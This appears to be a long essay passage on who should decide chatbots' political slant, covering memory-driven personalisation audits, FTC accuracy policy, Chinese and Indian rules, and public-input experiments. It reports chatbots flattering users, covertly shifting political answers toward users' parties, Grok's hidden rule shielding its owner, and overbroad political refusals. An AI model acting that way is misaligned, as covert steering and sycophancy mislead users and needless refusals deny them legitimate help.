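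A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In 100 conversations, it would support the charge about 45 times, oppose it 45 times, and suggest charging lorries 10 times. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but a resident who asks once may hear only one view. The model would also repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard post-training makes models match populations less closely. They suggest training on more text from the population concerned, which the developer can do but the resident can't.

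Only steerability gives users control. The other two are properties of the default, which the developer sets. They can conflict, because giving one balanced answer in every conversation doesn't match a population in which most people take a side. But a developer can make the default balanced and let users steer the model on request, and OpenAI's written rules come close to this.

### Preferences that users never chose

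Personalisation often happens without the user asking for it. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain their data. The histories contained 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory. Only 84 of these, or 4 percent, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that 95.36 percent of 7,051 memory updates were made automatically. It contrasts this with OpenAI's assurance on its help page that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

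An automatic note can still be accurate and welcome. Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had written, and users can review and delete them. But 52 percent contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and about 7 percent contained data in the categories European law protects most, such as health and political opinions. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's stated policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks.

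It is harder to test whether such notes affect political answers. In an early study of ChatGPT-3.5, Lazovich stated the user's politics before asking about public figures. Left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT political personas through its memory and custom instructions. *AI Pandering* (2026) used other language models to play users with various politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Researchers can control every detail of simulated users, but these users may reveal their politics far more clearly than real people do.

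The Princeton researchers used real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterms, they recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first described their party, ideology, feelings toward each party and voting intentions. The researchers didn't share these answers with ChatGPT, although it could have inferred some of them from earlier conversations.

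Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Political scientists had selected the questions, which covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. In one, a user who cared most about the cost of living asked whom to support in Texas's Senate race. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read the answers and could hide any part before sharing them.

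Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). The judges weren't told whether memory was on. Repeating the questions matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If two answers without memory already differ by 0.5 points on average, and answers with and without memory differ by 0.6, memory accounts for only the extra 0.1.

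That extra difference was about 0.1 points, or 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Memory also moved answers toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). If the same conversion from standard deviations to points applies, that shift is roughly 0.08 points, so memory would put a Democrat's and a Republican's answers about 0.17 points further apart on a scale that spans six points.

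The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice. They also found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. Writing for Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) quoted an earlier version of the findings, in which answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. CITP warns that the results are preliminary and the numbers may change.

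The average effect is small, at 0.1 points, and could include harmless cases. If ChatGPT knows that a user grows soybeans, an answer about tariffs is more useful if it discusses soybean exports, even if a judge rates it as more favourable to one party. But turning memory off leaves the user's name and location visible, so the comparison may miss part of the total effect of personalisation. The shift could also be larger than average for users who often discuss politics.

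The results matter most as a test of OpenAI's distinction between explicit and implicit changes. These users hadn't asked for answers closer to their party's views, and the shift was probably too subtle for them to notice. The *Model Spec* lists selective emphasis among the ways a model could steer someone. A developer could avoid the problem by preventing the model from using stored notes to answer political questions unless the user asks it to. Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, similarly suggests that a chatbot start with "a fairly generic answer" and let the conversation shape what follows (Fortune, 2025).

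Personalisation also makes bias harder for outsiders to study. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, points out that chatbots' answers vary between people and that researchers can't recover them afterwards to see what voters read. Anyone can test a default that all users share, but testing personalised answers requires volunteers like those in the Princeton study.

### Most answers come from the default

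Even good settings do little for people who never open them. There seems to be no public figure for how many ChatGPT users write custom instructions, change its personality or turn off memory. The closest evidence is from Dash and colleagues, who found that 25 of their 80 participants had asked ChatGPT to change its memory at least once. The share among ordinary users is probably lower, because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. But the method would have missed requests that were worded unusually.

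When OpenAI retired its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. This more widely quoted number is poor evidence that almost everyone accepts the default, because most users couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers.

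If few people change their settings, the default determines nearly all the answers the public reads. Suppose 5 percent of residents tell Alder to be balanced, which lowers the share of favourable answers they get from 70 to 50 percent. If everyone asks equally often, the overall share falls only to 69 percent. User control would help the residents who cared most but barely change the city's debate. A developer therefore can't defend a slanted default by saying that users can change it.

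Settings also last only as long as the company offers them. OpenAI removed a choice that some users valued when it retired GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interprets the move as an attempt to replace the choice of model with settings for style and tone. Those settings can make a new model sound like an old one, but they don't restore the old model's training.

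### When people choose agreement

GPT-4o also illustrates the worry that people will choose agreement over accuracy. Critics had called one version of it nearly sycophantic, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested its retirement partly because they found its replacement cold. That doesn't show that they wanted falsehoods. OpenAI (2026) says some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model. People can like a warm tone without wanting a chatbot to confirm their opinions, but a company that trains a chatbot for either trait may produce both.

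A slant that users choose can mislead them even when every statement is true. Supporters of the charge could pick an assistant that emphasises cleaner air, and opponents one that emphasises lost trade, and neither group would learn much about the other's reasons. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants read about historical events on Wikipedia or in accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write neutrally, with a liberal slant or with a conservative one, and the summaries differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Participants then gave their views on labour strikes and on using school curricula to promote social justice. PsyPost reports that such summaries can influence political beliefs, but participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long an effect lasts.

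It may help if users can recognise a chatbot's slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) paired people with chatbots designed to lean left or right, and most participants identified the lean correctly. Participants also felt politically closer to a bot that shared their views. If one person were picked at random from those with an opposing bot and another from those with a matching bot, the first would report the greater political distance about 29 percentage points more often than the second. A user who deliberately chose a conservative assistant should find its slant at least as easy to recognise, and can allow for it. The shifts in the Princeton audit were unannounced and much subtler.

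Users who know that an assistant is slanted still miss what the slant leaves out. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American partisans talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that took on a party identity and a position. The experiment found that talking with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, or one from the other party that agreed, reduced polarisation. An assistant set to share its user's party and all of its user's positions would never provide such a conversation. But the experimenters assigned these conversations, so the results don't show that people would choose them, or that a company would be right to impose them on users who had asked for something else.

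A developer can respect a chosen viewpoint without hiding the alternatives. If the resident asks for arguments against the charge, Alder can supply them in full and add one line, which she could switch off, saying that studies also found cleaner air. The facts should stay the same whichever side she picks, because her right to decide what matters to her doesn't extend to being misled about the traffic figures. She may still ask for invented figures, as satirists do, since she knows they are false. The *Model Spec* allows this.

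### Limits that protect other people

But her readers may not know. Suppose she asks Alder for 500 letters to the council, each from an invented resident who opposes the charge. She has chosen the slant and understands that the letters are fake, but the council hasn't agreed to be deceived, and residents who support the charge would lose influence. The premise that a chosen slant isn't imposed on the user doesn't apply to the council or those residents.

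OpenAI therefore sets some limits that no user can change. Its *Model Spec* rules out helping with serious violence and bars people from using the company's models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Rules like these can be necessary but still too broad. If Alder refused to help the resident write one honest letter in her own name because the subject was political, it would restrict her speech without protecting anyone on the council.

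## Developers, governments and the public as decision-makers

Users can't set the limits that apply to everyone, and most people never change the default answers, so someone else has to decide both. Developers decide now, governments increasingly want a say, and two developers have tried asking the public.

### The developer as editor

Developers can argue that shaping a model is a kind of editing, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. A newspaper's choice of articles, for example, counts as its own speech. The Supreme Court applied this idea to social networks in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority held that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and how to arrange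 them, and that a government may not override those choices to "un-bias" private speech.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want courts to treat AI the same way. They argue that a developer's choices of data, rewards and system prompt are expressive, and that users have a separate right to receive information. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda addressed to them.

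The Supreme Court has not said whether *Moody* covers chatbots. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) points out that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech.

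Barrett's question has different answers for the city's two chatbots. Birch's developer wrote "Present the congestion charge favourably", which is clearly a human choice to express a view. Alder's developer never took a position on the charge, so it would have to argue that its general choice of training data was expressive. Birch's deliberate, hidden slant therefore has the stronger claim to protection as the developer's speech, even though users would resent it most. Users' right to receive information could protect both chatbots' answers.

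The main objection to leaving the decision with developers is that a few of them reach so many people. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank. One newspaper can slant its coverage of the charge without much effect on the rest of the press, but a chatbot used by half the city could change the whole debate.

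Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF agree that market concentration is a concern but think competition law should address it. They cite a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court heard the argument that a few owners controlled the market for news, but still refused to let Florida force newspapers to print politicians' replies.

More competition would give each company less power, but it might not produce a wider range of answers, since rival chatbots already lean the same way on most tests. The First Amendment argument shows that the government may not make the choice, but it gives no reason to think that a developer will make it well.

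### How the Federal Trade Commission would police accuracy

In December 2025, President Trump began an attempt to have the US government judge chatbots' answers. His Executive Order 14365 told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) released a proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month.

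The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.

The FTC starts with the companies' marketing. It quotes OpenAI on making AI "more useful and reliable", Anthropic on training Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI on Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It infers from such lines that the companies have promised the best output their technology and resources allow. It also thinks that people believe this promise. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports that the FTC cites a Forbes column for the claim that more than 90 percent of users don't check AI answers.

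On this theory, a company breaks the promise if it secretly steers its model toward a goal that users didn't request and wouldn't expect, whatever its motive. Birch's developer would be an obvious target if it advertised the chatbot as accurate. The FTC's own example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

Errors that come from the limits of the technology are exempt. If Alder invents a traffic figure, its developer hasn't deceived anyone, but the developer could be liable for misleading users about how often this happens, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Alder's lean would probably be exempt too, because nobody designed it. But the boundary is unclear, because some effects, like that of C4's word list on African American English, are partly the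 result of a design decision and partly accidental.

A company can avoid liability by telling users that its model puts some other goal ahead of what they would expect. The notice has to be prominent enough to change their expectations, so a sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and later marketing must not hide it. Birch's developer could probably keep its line if it displayed a clear notice beside each answer about the charge.

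The last step in the FTC's argument concerns state law, with Colorado as the example. The state's original AI law gave companies broad duties to prevent discriminatory results. xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and a federal court put enforcement on hold. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC says the new version raises many of the same concerns, because a developer might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for its customers' discrimination. It argues that obeying a state law is no defence to deception, and that Section 5 overrides state law where the two conflict.

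The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 31 August 2026. Even a final version would not create new legal duties. The FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court that its reading of Section 5 was right.

### An official judge of truth

Groups that disagree about much else told the FTC that no agency should decide which political answers are accurate. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that promotes free enterprise, uses Ronald Reagan's election as an example. Anyone can check that he was the fortieth president, but historians can explain his victory by inflation, the Iran hostage crisis, his charm or a dozen other causes. If the FTC judged such answers, it would have to decide which explanations revealed an ideological bias.

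The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the FTC's theory to the press. The New York Times promises "all the news that's fit to print", and Fox News once called itself "Fair & Balanced". Many people think both fall short of these slogans, but few would want a federal agency to punish them for it.

Later administrations would also have this power. The Washington Legal Foundation warns of a commission that punishes chatbots for praising free markets. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine one that objects to how a model discusses climate science, vaccines or American history.

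The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and leaving editorial judgment alone. That argument is strongest for claims that someone can check. If a company says that its chatbot consults only peer-reviewed studies and it also consults a campaign's website, the FTC can prove the claim false without taking a side on the charge. A claim that a chatbot is "truth-seeking" is much harder to disprove. Sayyed would limit the policy to questions that can be checked, such as whether a system followed a stated rule or used the sources it named.

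### What consumers expect

The FTC's theory also depends on what people think they are getting when they use a chatbot. Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal, including the principle that AI companies must obey Section 5 like everyone else. But he argues that the FTC has assumed what those people think. Under its own rules, it normally needs evidence, such as a consumer survey, before it can read an unstated promise into an advertisement. It also usually treats vague boasts as "puffery", which reasonable people don't take literally. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used different words, so Sayyed would examine each company's claims separately.

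The figure on fact-checking doesn't settle what users expect, because a resident may accept Alder's answer without checking it and still expect the developer to have balanced accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, cites polls in which many Americans say they don't trust AI at all. But people often rely on things they don't fully trust, so those polls don't settle the question either.

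The Lawyers' Committee also complains that the FTC doesn't identify any consumer whom a company deceived while trying to comply with a state AI law. Sayyed says the main evidence for the claim that developers secretly train models to distort facts is one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

The FTC's examples all concern goals associated with the left, such as "so-called 'equity'". Grok's short-lived instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have been better evidence, because a product sold as truth-seeking had a hidden rule that protected its owner.

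Sayyed considers this selectivity a flaw in the argument as well as a constitutional risk. The FTC exempts some refusals and some limits imposed for cybersecurity. But an unexplained safety refusal steers a user away from her goal just as surely as an answer shaped by a hidden concern for equity does. He wants one rule for every undisclosed goal, with evidence of what users expected in each case.

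### When a correction improves accuracy

Civil rights groups object that the FTC treats the correction of discrimination as a distortion. The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a program that approves white applicants for rental housing and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. The committee says it is bizarre to suggest that a company deceives people by fixing such a program.

The fix reduces accuracy in some cases but not in others. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in each group would pay their rent, and the program approves exactly the 80 white applicants who would pay but only 60 of the 80 Black applicants who would. Approving the other 20 would make the program fairer and more accurate. But if 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would pay and 70 in the other, requiring equal approval rates would force the program to make some mistakes.

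The FTC's argument is strongest for corrections that contradict the facts, such as a rule that makes a model present some medieval popes as women. It is weak when the uncorrected model was wrong, because the correction then provides the accuracy the developer advertised.

The FTC could answer that it objects only to secret corrections. A landlord who bought the screening program might want to know about the change. But if only corrections required a prominent notice, the uncorrected program would look like the neutral one, even though it was less accurate.

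### Disclaimers and the right not to speak

The FTC presents disclosure as a solution, but forcing a company to disclose information can also violate the First Amendment. American courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that a model's training sources, system prompt or test results might qualify. They object to requiring a company to announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, because that would force it to accept the government's side of a disputed question.

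Under this distinction, a law could probably require Birch's developer to publish the hidden line, because the line already exists and publishing it wouldn't force the developer to take a new position. An order to describe the line as "ideological distortion" would be much harder to defend. Whether a law could require test results is less certain. The three groups think current benchmarks are too unreliable to be mandatory, which makes Alder's unintended lean harder to address by law than Birch's instruction.

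The Washington Legal Foundation doubts that disclaimers would help anyone. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that can cause cancer, and so many have put up the warning that most people ignore it. AI companies could likewise attach "This system may pursue objectives other than accuracy" to every answer, which would protect them from the FTC without giving the resident any information about the charge.

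### Support with conditions

Several commenters disliked state AI laws, as the FTC did, but disagreed with its remedy. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) says more than 1,800 AI-related bills are pending across the United States, most of them in the states. R Street, a free-market think tank, fears companies will have to build every model to suit the strictest state, but it also opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Cato thinks laws like Colorado's interfere with developers' speech, but it warns against replacing many regulators with one.

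Sayyed questions whether the FTC's theory can displace laws like Colorado's at all. If deception means a product doesn't match what the company promised, a company can obey Colorado's law and then tell users what it changed. By the FTC's own account, that disclosure removes the deception, so the company can comply with both state and federal law.

FDD came closer to endorsing the proposal. It called the statement "an important step" and asked the FTC to go further by requiring companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. It argued that such a label would let users judge the content themselves, without anyone having to rule on whether it is true.

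Such labels could work for a chatbot that searches the web, because the program can record which pages it used. They would work much less well for text the model learned in training, because most copies of Chinese state media's wording appear on other sites, as Waight and colleagues found.

### Buying a model and regulating everyone's

A government has more freedom when it chooses a model for its own offices than when it regulates the models everyone uses. If a city hall buys only chatbots that present both sides of the congestion charge, residents can still go home and use Birch, a chatbot that favours the charge, but they couldn't if the city banned such chatbots. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF therefore accept that Executive Order 14319, which sets neutrality rules for federal purchases, may well be lawful, but they reject similar rules for the private market.

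The distinction is clearer in law than in practice. A developer that wants federal contracts could give agencies a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot alone. But if it retrained its model to meet the government's terms and sold that same model to everyone, the government's preferences would affect private users too. An official could also use the threat of a lost contract to demand changes that no law would allow.

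### Official values in China and pressure in India

China regulates model output far more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. A disclaimer doesn't make forbidden content lawful, whereas the FTC would let a company keep an unpopular slant if it told its users.

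A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 turned these duties into tests. Developers must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They must also write at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

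These two tests may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 so often answered sensitive questions with an official statement. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail the second test, and one that answered freely could break the content rules. A model that states the government's position passes both tests. Researchers would need DeepSeek's training records to confirm this explanation.

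One argument for the Chinese approach is that a government can claim to represent a whole society, whereas a developer answers to its owners and customers. But that claim depends on whether citizens can criticise and replace the government, and China's content rules restrict such criticism.

India has relied more on pressure. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, the technology ministry told large platforms that their AI must not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to the public. Startups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement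 and asked platforms to label such models instead.

The ministry acted days after a chatbot had repeated criticism of India's leader, Narendra Modi, with an election weeks away. Although India is a democracy and a ban on biased models that threaten elections sounds reasonable, a company could easily decide that it was safest to say less about Modi, even if nobody had ordered it to.

### Human-rights law as a common standard

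International human-rights law offers a standard that no developer or single government wrote. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information of all kinds. A state may restrict this freedom only through a clear law, only as far as necessary, and only for one of a few listed purposes, such as national security or the rights of others. The treaty binds states. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give companies a responsibility to respect such rights too, but the principles are not legally binding.

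A developer could apply the same test to its own restrictions. If its model refuses to write a flyer against Thailand's king, the developer might say that it wants to protect users from prison. That is a serious purpose for a user in Bangkok, but the refusal is broader than necessary for a user in Australia, where the Oversight Board ran its tests. A warning about Thai law would protect travellers while restricting speech less. The test would also let a developer refuse to help someone incite violence, which the treaty requires states to prohibit when it amounts to incitement to national, racial or religious hatred.

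The standard works best for refusals and bans. It gives very little guidance on whether Alder should favour the charge in 70 percent of its answers or 50, because the resident is free to find other views in either case. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and one could argue that hidden persuasion violates this right, but it isn't clear how much slant would count as a violation.

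Governments also differ in how far they accept the treaty. The United States ratified it with reservations, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. A company that followed Article 19 in China would soon break Chinese law. The *Guiding Principles* tell companies to obey local law and to look for ways to honour human rights when the two conflict. The company must still decide whether to comply, withdraw or restrict the model only in that country.

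### Asking the public to write the rules

The public has the most obvious claim to decide, since it has to live with the answers. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare and correct answers. To test how the public might decide, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one in a 2023 experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*.

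The participants used Polis, an online tool for large discussions. They could vote on rules that others had proposed or add new ones, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted them into two groups by their voting patterns. The organisers then favoured statements that both groups supported.

The scoring method rewards broad agreement. Roughly, it takes the share of each group that accepts a statement and multiplies those shares together. If 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other accept a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A statement that 60 percent of both groups accept scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although average support is 60 percent in both cases. Stray's proposal for neutral answers uses a similar idea.

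The public's constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and gave similar results on a test of political opinions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, which included race, gender and disability.

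The lack of political change may be partly due to the method. Some participants proposed that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and others proposed that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither statement won enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. The process produced rules that most people could accept, but it left out the disputes that lead people to call chatbots biased, and a model still has to respond when a user raises them.

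The effect on Anthropic's products was small. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic decided whom to invite, how to turn participants' statements into principles and which result to use.

In OpenAI's 2025 *Collective alignment* survey, participants ranked possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with the ones its written rules implied, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules, and decided which to accept.

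OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, mostly as clarifications, and rejected or postponed others. It rejected one that would have let its models write more political content tailored to particular audiences, because it feared large-scale political targeting. That may have been wise, since a campaign could use such content to manipulate voters who never took part in the survey. But it also shows that the participants were advisers and that OpenAI made the final decision.

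### Who counts as the public

Both projects were too small to represent everyone the models affect. Anthropic's organisers chose participants to reflect the adult population of the United States by age, sex, income and region, although people use Claude in many other countries. OpenAI included more nationalities, but too few people of each to estimate national opinion precisely. If 10 of 1,000 participants come from one country and half of those 10 prefer an answer, the margin of error for that country is about 31 percentage points either way, even if the 10 are a random sample.

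A larger survey would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to choose which population to survey. If the city let its residents decide how a local chatbot discusses the charge, commuters from the suburbs would have no vote. Giving everyone in the region an equal vote might let the commuters outvote the people who breathe the air in the centre. An even larger vote would be worse for small groups. Uyghur speakers, for example, would have almost no influence on a worldwide poll, even one about answers in Uyghur.

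Participants also need time to learn what they are deciding. "Be impartial" is an easy rule to support, but people may disagree once they see that it could mean refusing to answer, presenting both sides equally or following the evidence. A randomly chosen assembly could spend several days examining such cases, but it would involve far fewer people than a survey.

### Whom people trust

Surveys don't clearly favor either companies or governments as decision-makers. In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew reported that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Fifty-five percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

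Trust also varies by government. Later in 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government and 53 percent trusted the European Union, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Most of the leading chatbots come from American and Chinese companies, so many people use models from a country they don't trust to regulate AI.

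Disclosure is more popular than any of the proposed decision-makers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts. But people can favour transparency without agreeing on who should write the prompt. Pew asked about AI in general, and someone might trust the government to prevent dangerous uses of AI but not to edit what a chatbot says about the government's own congestion charge.
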